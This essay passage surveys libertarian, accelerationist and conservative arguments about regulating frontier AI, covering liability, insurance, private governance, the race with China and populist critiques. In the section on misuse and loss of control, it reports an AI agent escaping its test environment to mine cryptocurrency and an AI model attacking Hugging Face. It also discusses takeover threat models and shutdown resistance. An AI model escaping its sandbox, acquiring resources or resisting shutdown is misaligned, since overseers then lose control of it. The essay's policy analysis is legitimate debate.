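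Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, applies the same reasoning to AI in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026). If Anthropic is worth $800 billion and someone uses its model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, Anthropic can pay at most 16% of the loss, and other people bear the remaining $4.2 trillion. If such an attack has a 1% chance of happening and a $20 billion safety programme would remove that risk, the programme would spare society an expected loss of $50 billion. It would spare Anthropic's shareholders only $8 billion, so on financial grounds alone they would not pay for it.

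Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such disasters. This slightly overstates the problem, because losing $800 billion is a powerful deterrent. But a $5 trillion disaster would cost the shareholders no more than a $1 trillion one, so they have no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

The problem is less severe if a firm is liable only for negligence. A firm that takes proper care then escapes liability altogether, so even a fairly poor firm may find care worth the money. But a court has to know what proper care is, and there is no settled standard for frontier models.

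Compulsory insurance is another remedy. Firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. The blog Overcoming Bias argues for requiring insurance on these grounds. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful when insurers cannot.

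Car insurance shows how private regulation can go well. The Institute for Law & AI describes insurers as private regulators who offer safety training and monitor driving because fewer crashes mean smaller losses. An AI insurer would find it harder to tell whether a lab had trained a model safely, and it would have no long record of accidents to use in setting premiums.

### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of MIRI makes an extreme version of the argument in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023). He starts with a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust. A libertarian can demand that the neighbour pay for the damage and still believe in free markets. If the damage might exceed the neighbour's wealth, insurance can cover the difference. For example, if a hundred people each have a 1% chance of doing damage worth ten times what they own, and each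 puts a tenth of their wealth into a common fund, the fund can pay for the one accident they should expect. Soares thinks that people who take large risks without such insurance are stealing from those who would bear the losses.

Ordinary insurance doesn't work for an accident that would kill everyone. An insurer would sell the policy for almost nothing, because no one would survive to make a claim. That price would be too low to change the AI company's behaviour, and the victims would get nothing. Soares therefore wants the company to pay each person it endangers before it takes the risk. A commenter pointed out that this payment buys permission and isn't insurance. Soares's proposal is also Nozick's policy of paying everyone exposed to the risk.

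Buying Americans' permission to expose them to a 1% risk of death would cost about $44 trillion, well over a year of the country's output. This values a life at $13 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use, so the risk costs $130,000 for each of 340 million people. A company worth $800 billion could pay each American about $2,350 if it gave up everything it owned. At the same rate, that would buy permission for a risk of roughly 1 in 5,500, and the company would have nothing left to pay the people it owed in other countries.

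Soares would like people to enforce the payment without violence, by refusing to trade with companies that do not pay. But he doubts that the world can organise this, whereas states already exist and have cooperated to control nuclear weapons. He therefore supports a state-enforced global shutdown of AI development until people understand the technology or can handle it, though he calls governments a last resort and doesn't expect their intervention to work. His point was that even a strong believer in free markets should object to companies imposing this risk on everyone else. He told critics that he was not offering a finished policy.

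### Who sets the price, and who collects it

The price of consent depends on the probability of catastrophe, which is disputed. One commenter used forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, which would put the price for Americans at about $17 trillion. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% would put it at $442 trillion. Even that may be too low, because people demand disproportionately more to accept larger risks. Another commenter would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but would refuse any sum if already rich. If everyone must agree, one person who refuses any sum can veto the project. A court could set the price without that person's agreement, but the payment would then no longer buy consent, which was the reason for demanding it.

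Soares suggests that betting markets could estimate the risk. But a market on extinction has the same defect as the insurance policy, since anyone who correctly bets on extinction will not be alive to collect.

This uncertainty weakens the case for any exact charge more than it weakens the case for restriction. At any of these probabilities, the charge would be far more than an AI company could pay. The companies would need to show that the risk is below about 1 in 5,500, but several of their own leaders and researchers think it is much higher.

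Another objection is that people can call almost anything an externality. A commenter on Soares's post imagined bans on hamburgers because of climate change, and on gay sex because God might send a hurricane. Someone else replied that a person who admits his litter hurts wildlife but refuses to pay is shirking a debt, while a person who denies that his sex life causes hurricanes is disputing the facts. In the second case, a court would have to decide who is right. Some AI companies are like the litterer, because their own scientists expect a substantial risk of extinction. Others deny the danger, and they are entitled to ask for evidence.

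Soares's argument applies to a company that might kill people, but it does not cover every way in which AI might ruin them. Under libertarian principles, a shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop has no claim against it. Likewise, a strict libertarian would have no complaint if AI systems gradually took every job and outbid humans for land and energy, without force or fraud.

Collecting the payment would probably require a state. A boycott works only if nearly everyone joins, and a company that expected to build superintelligence could offer partners a great deal to keep trading with it. An organisation able to assess the charge and close any laboratory that refused to pay would have much the same power as a government. Libertarians who want no state cannot easily accept this, but those who want a minimal state can, because they already expect it to protect people from violence and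 theft. Supporters of a minimal state still have reason to worry about the officials who would estimate the risk, since officials who can charge people for harm they have not yet done could use the same power against activities that are merely unpopular.

### Dean Ball's exception

Ball reaches a narrower conclusion than Soares. He describes himself as a classical liberal in his thinking and a conservative in his affections, and he opposes nearly all AI regulation. He rejects new laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addictive design, as well as taxes meant to protect jobs from AI. He opposes pauses and is sceptical of existential risk. He makes an exception only for rules against catastrophic misuse, such as an attack on hospitals, banks or power plants.

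Ball gives four reasons. The obvious one is that catastrophes are very bad. He also considers national defence one of the main purposes of a state. His economic reason is the $5 trillion example. The practical reason, which he suspects is the most important, is that security agencies will not ignore models that people can use as weapons. Ball fears that these agencies will try to keep advanced AI for themselves, and he sees the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. A government monopoly would give officials an unprecedented tool of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits. Ball thinks that libertarians who deny the catastrophic risks will only delay state intervention a little, and that they should define limits on the state's role before it claims unlimited authority over AI.

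The economist Tyler Cowen takes a similar view in *A simple model of AI governance* (2026). Cowen trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any administration. But he thinks a government that feels it has no control will seize the whole industry, so he wants "perpetual interference" that does some good for safety and gives officials limited influence, along with the feeling of having it.

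This argument depends on a prediction that officials will intervene even without a law authorizing them to license AI, but would be satisfied with a limited role if given one. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June supports the first part, since Congress had passed no such law, but does not show the second. A libertarian who accepts Robert Higgs's account of government growth would expect officials to take the limited role and then ask for more.

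### Misuse and loss of control

Ball's exception covers people who misuse AI but not AI that escapes control. He explains why in an essay titled *2023*, written in 2026. He expects machines more intelligent than humans, probably within a decade, but he thinks intelligence alone achieves less than many safety researchers assume. A genius raised by Aristotle could not have invented modern science just by thinking hard, because science needs experiments, and experiments take time. Ball adds Hayek's point that much knowledge is scattered among many people. For example, no single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows everything its employees collectively know. An AI that wanted to take over the world would need capital and hidden knowledge, would have to deal with unpredictable systems, and would keep running into human oversight. Ball thinks these obstacles together make success highly unlikely.

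In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, Alon (2026) answers each point. An AI agent called ROME broke out of its test environment during training and mined cryptocurrency, so software can already acquire resources without instructions. Hidden knowledge can be stolen, as it was when TSMC engineers took more than 1,000 photographs of confidential chip processes and when at least eight spies passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project. An AI would only have to handle complex systems better than its human opponents, not predict them perfectly. A reader of Ball's essay similarly objected that the takeover in AI 2027 relies on politics, factories and bioweapons, none of which requires godlike intelligence.

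Ball's obstacles are a good argument against an overnight takeover but a weaker one against a takeover that takes years, because an AI could use that time to run experiments, earn money and hire people. Ball told Wiblin that a power-seeking AI would probably create enormous economic value, as successful corporations do, instead of staging a violent uprising. That is less frightening than a sudden attack, but an AI that grew rich this way would have overcome the first of his obstacles.

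It is also hard to write a law that separates misuse from loss of control. An attack like the one in the Hugging Face incident would do a hospital the same damage whether or not a criminal had ordered it, and the company would be just as unable to pay. Ball's economic reason therefore applies equally to both dangers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control together among the severe risks that regulation should address. Ball also supported California's 2025 frontier law, which covers both.

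Ball has another reason for the distinction. Alignment means giving a model values and making it keep to them, which requires a company to decide what is right. Ball considers those decisions speech protected by the First Amendment, so he thinks government should not choose the values. This is a serious objection to an official standard of good character for AI, but a much weaker objection to testing whether a model disables its monitoring or resists shutdown, because officials can run that test without taking a position on ethics or politics.

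### Private bodies between the state and the laboratories

Ball wants private institutions to supervise the laboratories so that the state is less directly involved. In the usual version, government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed a similar idea under the name "regulatory markets". Ball compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners review how a bank manages its risks and tell it what to fix, without approving each product. He insists in *On Private Governance* that this does not mean letting the industry govern itself.

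The bodies might still depend too much on the industry, a concern raised in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A verifier that competes for clients can win them by being lenient, and with so few frontier developers, losing one client would hurt. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to Ball from writers who also dislike heavy regulation, likewise doubts the verifiers' independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry that does not yet exist. Ball could accept the point about speed and still oppose government assessors, because he wants to keep the government from gaining that much control.

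In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agrees with Ball's general vision but sees limits where AI becomes transformative or a matter of national security. Private supervision works best when developers need customers who care about certification. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own research, or builds it for the military, needs such customers less.

Liability is the other difficulty. In Ball's original design, developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This gives companies a reason to accept supervision, but it removes even the 16% of the loss they would otherwise bear. It makes sense only if the verifiers prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. That is a better incentive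 than a certification fee, but no private insurer could pay $5 trillion either, and Shavell's problem would return for any loss larger than the insurer's capital.

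## Accelerationists and the technology right

Accelerationists judge a policy by whether it makes technology advance faster, while libertarians ask what the state may do to people who have harmed nobody. The two groups often agree, because regulation usually slows technology down, but accelerationists have no objection in principle to a government that speeds it up.

### From Nick Land to the manifesto

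Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, saw capitalism and computing as a single self-reinforcing process. In his account, markets fund better machines, which speed up markets, and governments, traditions and eventually human beings lose the ability to control the process. Land, who wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", welcomed this outcome.

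Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 under a name chosen to mock effective altruism. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in 2023. Verdon and his co-writers borrowed a theory that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use up energy. They argued that life does this well, civilisation does it better, and machine intelligence might do it better still, so people should help the process along. In their founding notes, they disclaim any particular allegiance to biological life. Their conclusion does not follow from the physics, because the existence of a physical tendency is not a reason to promote it.

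Marc Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 lists both Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints", but it is more cheerful, and in it machines serve people. Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein*, connects the manifesto's opening sentence, "We are being lied to", to its defence of technology and free markets. Andreessen was also changing parties, and the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, citing the New York Times, attributes his move towards Trump to President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires' income.

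By 2026 people with these views held power in Washington. The investor David Sacks co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks called the fear of AI "a panic" and said safety was up to the developers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves. Investors who share these views also finance Leading the Future, a campaign network.

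Some people who want rapid progress also support a slower pace. Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call in September to slow frontier AI development. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) adapted a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An industry that causes a disaster may lose more time to the public reaction than it would have lost to caution.

### The argument for speed

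The case that Andreessen and his allies make has four premises:

1. Growth is the source of nearly everything good.
2. Intelligence drives growth. Populations shrink and natural resources run short, so only new technology can keep growth going, and technology comes from thinking.
3. Slowing AI therefore costs lives.
4. If America slows down, China will not, and China will win.

The first premise leaves open who benefits. Andreessen's answer relies on the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. But prices fell only after competitors copied the innovations, and a company far ahead of its rivals in AI might keep much more than 2%. Lower prices also help only people who have an income. Employers in Nordhaus's period needed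 workers, whereas an AI that could do nearly every job would cut wages as well as prices. In the manifesto, Andreessen rejects one obvious remedy, a universal basic income, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". He expects new jobs to replace the old ones. That happened after earlier inventions, but none of those inventions could also do the new jobs.

The manifesto calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Amodei shares much of the feeling behind this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow AI development, and simple arithmetic shows how it can be reasonable to hold both views. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced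 AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, but it would save more lives than that on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For a 90-day delay, the reduction would need to be more than about 0.2 points.

Counting future generations makes delay look even less harmful. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. An accelerationist can reply that a delay may not reduce the risk, particularly if a rival uses the time to catch up.

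### The race with China

Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would dominate it. The argument is that whoever leads in AI will have better weapons and a richer economy, that the Chinese government would use such a lead to extend surveillance and control, and that an American slowdown would give China more time to get ahead.

Amodei accepts part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and gives this as one reason to oppose a pause. But he thinks democracies have time to be careful. In January he said China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, America can keep its lead by withholding chips and use part of that lead to work on safety.

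The race argument also depends on the assumption that the winner will control what it builds. As an invented example, suppose that racing raises America's chance of finishing first from 60% to 90% but lowers the winner's chance of keeping control from 95% to 60%. The chance of an advanced AI under American control then falls from 57% to 54%, and the chance that the winner loses control rises from 5% to 40%. With these figures, even someone who cared only about beating China would do better to go slowly. As Oldenburg and Papyshev read MIRI's account, power eventually passes to the AI systems themselves, so neither country wins.

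Andreessen responds that AI is only mathematics and code, which people own and control, and that it has no motives of its own. If he is right, developers give up little control by racing, and the argument holds. But some of the people building these systems are less confident. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The race premise is therefore no answer to people who fear loss of control, because it assumes they are wrong.

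### Less government, or government on its side?

Three policies separate the technology right from the libertarians whose arguments it borrows.

The technology right wants Washington to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Supporters argue that because a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, a strict law in California can affect customers in Texas who had no vote on it. They add that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups most and that delays help China. Libertarians are divided because preemption removes state rules by enlarging federal power. Trump's December 2025 order enlarged that power by telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and by threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

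The complaint that states would write fifty different AI rulebooks is an argument for one good federal rulebook. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 did not include one, as Amodei points out in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). This suggests that the moratorium's supporters objected more to strict rules than to inconsistent ones. Sacks's opposition to Amodei's own plan is weaker evidence of this, because that plan would let states go further than the federal law and so would not end the inconsistency.

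On chips and energy, the camp wants less government in some ways and more in others. When an OpenAI executive suggested in November 2025 that government might guarantee the financing of AI chips, Sacks answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI. If one company failed, he said, others would take its place. A libertarian would agree, and would also welcome the administration's faster permits for power plants and data centres. But in August 2025 the administration had taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and Senator Rand Paul asked whether this was a step towards socialism. In November the administration lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. An accelerationist can defend both decisions as ways to get chips and power sooner, but a libertarian can't defend them on those grounds.

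The technology right accuses Anthropic of slowing America down, yet Anthropic wants stricter controls on chip exports to China. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports to tighten these controls. Sacks has favoured selling some American chips abroad so that other countries, including China, do not come to depend on the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China if the government received 25% of the revenue, a condition that a libertarian might oppose while supporting the sale itself.

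The two sides mean different things by winning. Sacks has measured success by how much of the world uses American chips and models, while Amodei worries about who first builds an extremely powerful system. Selling chips helps with the first aim and may hurt the second. It is therefore hard to argue both that China is too close for America to spare 90 days for safety and that China should have better chips. Someone who holds both positions has to believe that the H200 would give China very little help. The camp also does not oppose export controls consistently, since Sacks defended the June order that used them against Anthropic's models.

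### Up-wing and down-wing

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" says that techno-optimists may be left-wing or right-wing. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) argued that the manifesto is still political. Others have proposed a second political axis for disputes of this kind, with "up" for radical technological expansion and "down" for limits.

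Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces the idea to the futurist F.M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. In *Upwingers* (1973), Esfandiary complained that the left and the right both accepted the basic human predicament and tried only to improve life within it. An up-winger accepted no limit as permanent, including death. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later turned this into a division over present policy between up-wingers, who take risks for the sake of progress, and down-wingers, who take precautions and put the environment first.

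Thomas also draws on Dan Zimmer's account of where the two attitudes came from. Cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control and communication in animals and machines, described living things as complex systems that process information. Up-wing thinkers focused on the information processing and came to value intelligence, which they thought might one day no longer depend on biology. Down-wing thinkers were more interested in how the parts of a system depend on each other, and came to value the wisdom to live within such a system.

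The axis explains some alliances that the left-right divide does not. The socialist scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal had hopes for technology that a libertarian like Max More, a founder of modern transhumanism, could share. Left-wing and right-wing populists can both oppose a data centre. But the axis leaves out ownership, on which Bernal and More would have disagreed. It also has no good place for someone who wants fusion power, space travel and a cure for ageing but would ban superintelligence. Thomas, who sides with the down wing, treats longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) as an up-wing ideology. Yet Bostrom, whom he names as its main inspiration, made the calculation that favours a ten-million-year delay.

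### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it harms people, but he did not think all of it should be accelerated equally. He wanted to speed up inventions that make defence easier rather than those that make attack easier, an approach he called d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

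Buterin's examples include air filters and vaccines against pandemics, encryption, and software that a computer can prove free of certain errors. These also serve a political purpose, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. Buterin thought, for example, that Switzerland's mountains had helped it stay free. By this standard, a world government that watches everyone and a single company that builds superintelligence first are both failures. Peter Thiel fears such a government and MIRI fears such a company, so d/acc addresses the concerns of two camps that usually oppose each other.

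Sorting technologies into defensive and offensive is harder than Buterin's examples suggest. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and cryptographers can use the warning to prepare. But a model that helps cryptographers find weaknesses would also help a thief find them. Publishing defensive tools also does not stop another company from building a system that nobody can control.

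Buterin saw this second problem. In a follow-up in January 2025, he proposed making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that was not enough, building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist, but this cut would be much more drastic than anything in Amodei's plan.

### Sacks against Amodei

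Amodei's plan of November 2026 would require frontier developers to assess risks, undergo outside audits and admit evaluators. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. The plan still matters because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton, 2026).

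Sacks called the rules "regulatory capture". He wrote that they impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic has a motive to want regulation because it must keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval.

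One answer is that a frontier law need not cover small models. Sacks partly accepted this in October, when Anthropic was circulating a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, since computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold catches more companies every year. VandeHei and Allen report safety advocates' reply that small models are dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. That reply weakens Amodei's position, because if the law has to cover small models, Sacks is right about which companies will struggle to pay.

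The plan's terms are better evidence against the charge. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one lenient federal law and protection from lawsuits. Amodei would let states be stricter, and he says that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. He also rejects Sacks's view that liability alone is enough, and he has the better argument, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most.

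Anthropic's October draft bill looks worse. Hashim (2026), who wants stricter rules than Sacks does, found it much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Hashim said it read like a victory for Anthropic's business interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) drew a different lesson from the company's commercial success: even a sincere Amodei should not decide how the industry is regulated.

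Legislators can meet much of Sacks's objection without deciding what Amodei wants. California's frontier law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up that crosses the computing threshold can have lighter duties than Anthropic. The law does not cover small downloadable models, and neither the liability Sacks favors nor the evaluators Amodei favors would do much about a model once its developer has given it away.

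## Conservatives: nation, family, faith and the human person

Conservatives value inherited institutions such as the family, the church, the town and the nation, and they expect anyone who wants to replace one to show that the replacement will be better. Accelerationists want faster change, but the two groups began governing the United States together in January 2025, and some people on both sides hoped for a lasting partnership. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* describes the Department of Government Efficiency, which sent technology workers to shrink federal agencies, as the alliance's most ambitious result. The essay concludes that the alliance collapsed within a year and that the technology industry's priorities prevailed.

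### Three camps on the right

Luke Nicastro sorted the right into three camps in an August 2026 analysis for The American Conservative. The Skeptics come mostly from the right's religious and populist wings and include Senator Josh Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah, Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox. They want to limit data-centre construction and children's access to chatbots. The techno-optimists, such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, are the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to the White House. Most elected Republicans belong to a camp in between. They favour business by habit, often know little about AI policy, and usually side with the optimists while making minor concessions to voters. For example, they ask data centres to pay for their own electricity but do not support the Skeptics' stricter bills.

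Nicastro admits that a person's camp does not predict all of their positions. Optimists disagree with one another about selling chips to China, and Optimists and Skeptics are each divided over whether government should own shares in AI companies. He calls Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, the Optimists' most eloquent spokesman, although many Optimists reject the rules against catastrophic misuse that Ball supports.

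Nicastro expected the optimists to keep their lead, partly because the Skeptics lack a coherent positive vision. Friedrich Hayek made a similar complaint about conservatives in general in 1960, writing that they could slow a development but not offer another direction. The Skeptics have arguments for restraint, but the populists, traditionalists and religious believers among them start from different premises.

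### The national-populist argument

Populists object first that a few companies nobody elected have the power to build a technology that will change everyone's life. According to Blaze Media, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, reduces the issue to "Who controls the country?" and asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people will run it. Populists also expect these companies to replace workers. They remember that economists promised gains from global trade and that many factory towns lost their jobs anyway. They also believe a government owes its own citizens a livelihood, even if that means somewhat less growth. They conclude that elected officials should decide how far and how fast AI goes.

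Populists have had some influence on the administration. INODS UNVEIL's *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」* (2026), a Japanese review of the split, cites a CNN report that Sacks and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis clashed in Vice President J.D. Vance's office in November 2025. Davis accused Sacks of forcing AI through without Congress. The next month Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but it made exceptions for child protection and for rules on data centres. These exceptions did not satisfy Bannon, who called the order "entirely unenforceable", as Raw Story reported.

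In 2026 more than 60 Trump allies urged him to require testing and approval of powerful models before release, according to The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism*. On 21 May Trump called off even a voluntary framework, though he signed an order for one in June. Hawley has gone further than the president. He and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. At a hearing on rogue AI in the autumn, Hawley said companies should be liable for the harm their models cause. Democrats praised him for it, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico.

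These proposals do not address the complaint about jobs. Testing and liability may keep dangerous models off the market, but a model that passed every test could replace just as many workers. A populist who put jobs first would have to consider taxing automation, strengthening unions or giving the public a share of the profits. Nicastro observes that Republicans find such questions uncomfortable. Hawley's bills better address the complaint about power, because they would make the companies answer to courts and officials.

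### "Algorithmic immigrants"

On 9 September 2026, while Republicans gathered in Dallas for a midterm convention, a new right-wing group called The Foundation held a debate across town. Joe Allen, an ally of Bannon, faced Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Allen called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants", who he said would take people's jobs. He said these immigrants had "already broken out and invaded other companies", referring to an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face.

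*The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* (Novak, 2026) quotes more of the speech. Allen called AI "the greater replacement", a reference to the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. He also compared a data centre to a mosque, saying people would not want one nearby because the worshippers "don't want the same future I do". Lonsdale replied that he was "obsessed with civil liberties" and that hostility to AI and surveillance was partly a "psyop from the left".

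In *AI loses a Dallas debate*, Smith (2026) declared Allen the winner. So did Novak, who was not in the room and judged by the applause. Their verdicts are evidence of what pleased a hard-right audience on one evening, but we can infer little from them about Republican voters in general.

Allen's image lets such an audience judge AI by beliefs it already holds. Many of its members think that an elite admitted outsiders to get cheap labour, that the outsiders do not share their values, and that nobody asked the residents. They can apply these beliefs to a data centre without forming any view about machine intelligence. The image presents loss of control, usually a technical subject, as a kind of illegal entry. It also makes opposition to AI sound right-wing, so Lonsdale's charge of a left-wing plot has little force.

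The comparison depends on prejudice against Muslims and immigrants, and it describes AI poorly. Immigrants are people who decide to move and who keep their wages, whereas an AI system does a job because a company built or bought it, and the company keeps the savings. Treating AI as a foreigner can therefore direct anger away from the owners, whom populists originally set out to blame. Closing the border would not help, since the firms Allen named are American.

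Allen made a better argument later in the debate. He said that if a company's employees whispered to a child to kill himself, prosecutors would charge them, so the company should not be let off because its software did it instead. This is close to Hawley's case for liability. Allen was also uneasy about the government's plans for AI. He objected to images of Trump with robots, and said Americans could reasonably imagine that robot soldiers "will not always be pointed outward".

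### The traditionalist argument

Edmund Burke argued in 1790, against the French revolutionaries, that each person's stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on what many generations have learned. On this view, customs and institutions contain knowledge that nobody has written down. A reformer sees only the purposes of an institution that he can name, so he may destroy others without noticing. For example, a law firm might give all its junior work to AI and save money for ten years, then discover that its lawyers had needed that work to learn how to do senior jobs. A traditionalist expects superintelligence to cause losses like this in every institution at once, too quickly for anyone to repair them.

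Some traditionalists also treat strong public unease as evidence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank better known for defending free markets, has convened a Council on AI Ethics made up mostly of social conservatives. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, the council's founding document draws on the "wisdom of repugnance", the bioethicist Leon Kass's idea that ordinary people's gut reactions are a worthy starting point for ethics. Kass's thinking influenced an attempt to ban human cloning, and the article suggests that the council's arguments could support a ban on superintelligence, although the council itself avoids policy. Gut reactions can show that something needs examination, but they cannot settle whether it is wrong, since many people once felt the same disgust at interracial marriage.

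Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* interprets American mistrust of AI as a surviving "spirit of liberty" and contrasts it with warmer opinion in China. But Chinese respondents may view AI more favorably just because they have seen new technology make them richer.

*The Right Needs AI Realism* bases its case on self-government. A republic needs citizens who can judge for themselves, but AI increasingly selects, summarises and writes what they read. People may become unable to tell where persuasion ends and their own judgment begins. The essay also defends local consent, using the example of a proposed data centre and energy project on about 40,000 acres in Box Elder County, Utah. It argues that accountable people should make high-stakes decisions and that public agencies should be able to audit and replace their AI systems. It does not advocate that America stop building AI or create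 "a new priesthood of regulators".

Some writers on AI alignment use the traditionalist premise to criticize their own field. A well-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown up closer together. The conservative critics think this treats disagreement as a fault to remove. They argue that if AI gave everyone a culture that suited them, nobody would need to compromise, and people would lose the personal growth that comes from living with others who want different things. They would rather AI helped communities maintain their norms and work through their own disputes.

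The main objection is that this view underestimates how much AI will change. Communities might lose their norms without deciding to give them up, because those that let AI run everything would outcompete them for money and land. An unbeatable AI acting as a world authority could protect the old ways by force, but few conservatives want to be ruled by one. The Amish show that a community can refuse much modern technology and still grow. But they rely on the state to protect their property, and they sell their neighbours goods that those neighbours need. People with different values tolerate each other partly because they depend on each other, and advanced AI could end that dependence.

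The conservative critics largely accept the forecast. They say the present course will not preserve anyone's values, so they want to discuss alternatives, though they do not claim to have found one. Their argument therefore supports slowing down more clearly than it supports any particular design for AI. They also have to explain why democracy and mediation are acceptable, since these resolve conflicts too. They answer that in both cases people resolve the conflicts themselves.

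### The religious argument

Christian critics of AI start from the belief that God made human beings in his own image, so a person's worth does not depend on ability. In their view, outperforming everyone would not give a machine human dignity or take it from the people it replaced. They also believe that people answer to God for what they make. Effective accelerationism's founding notes, which profess no allegiance to biological life, conflict with both beliefs.

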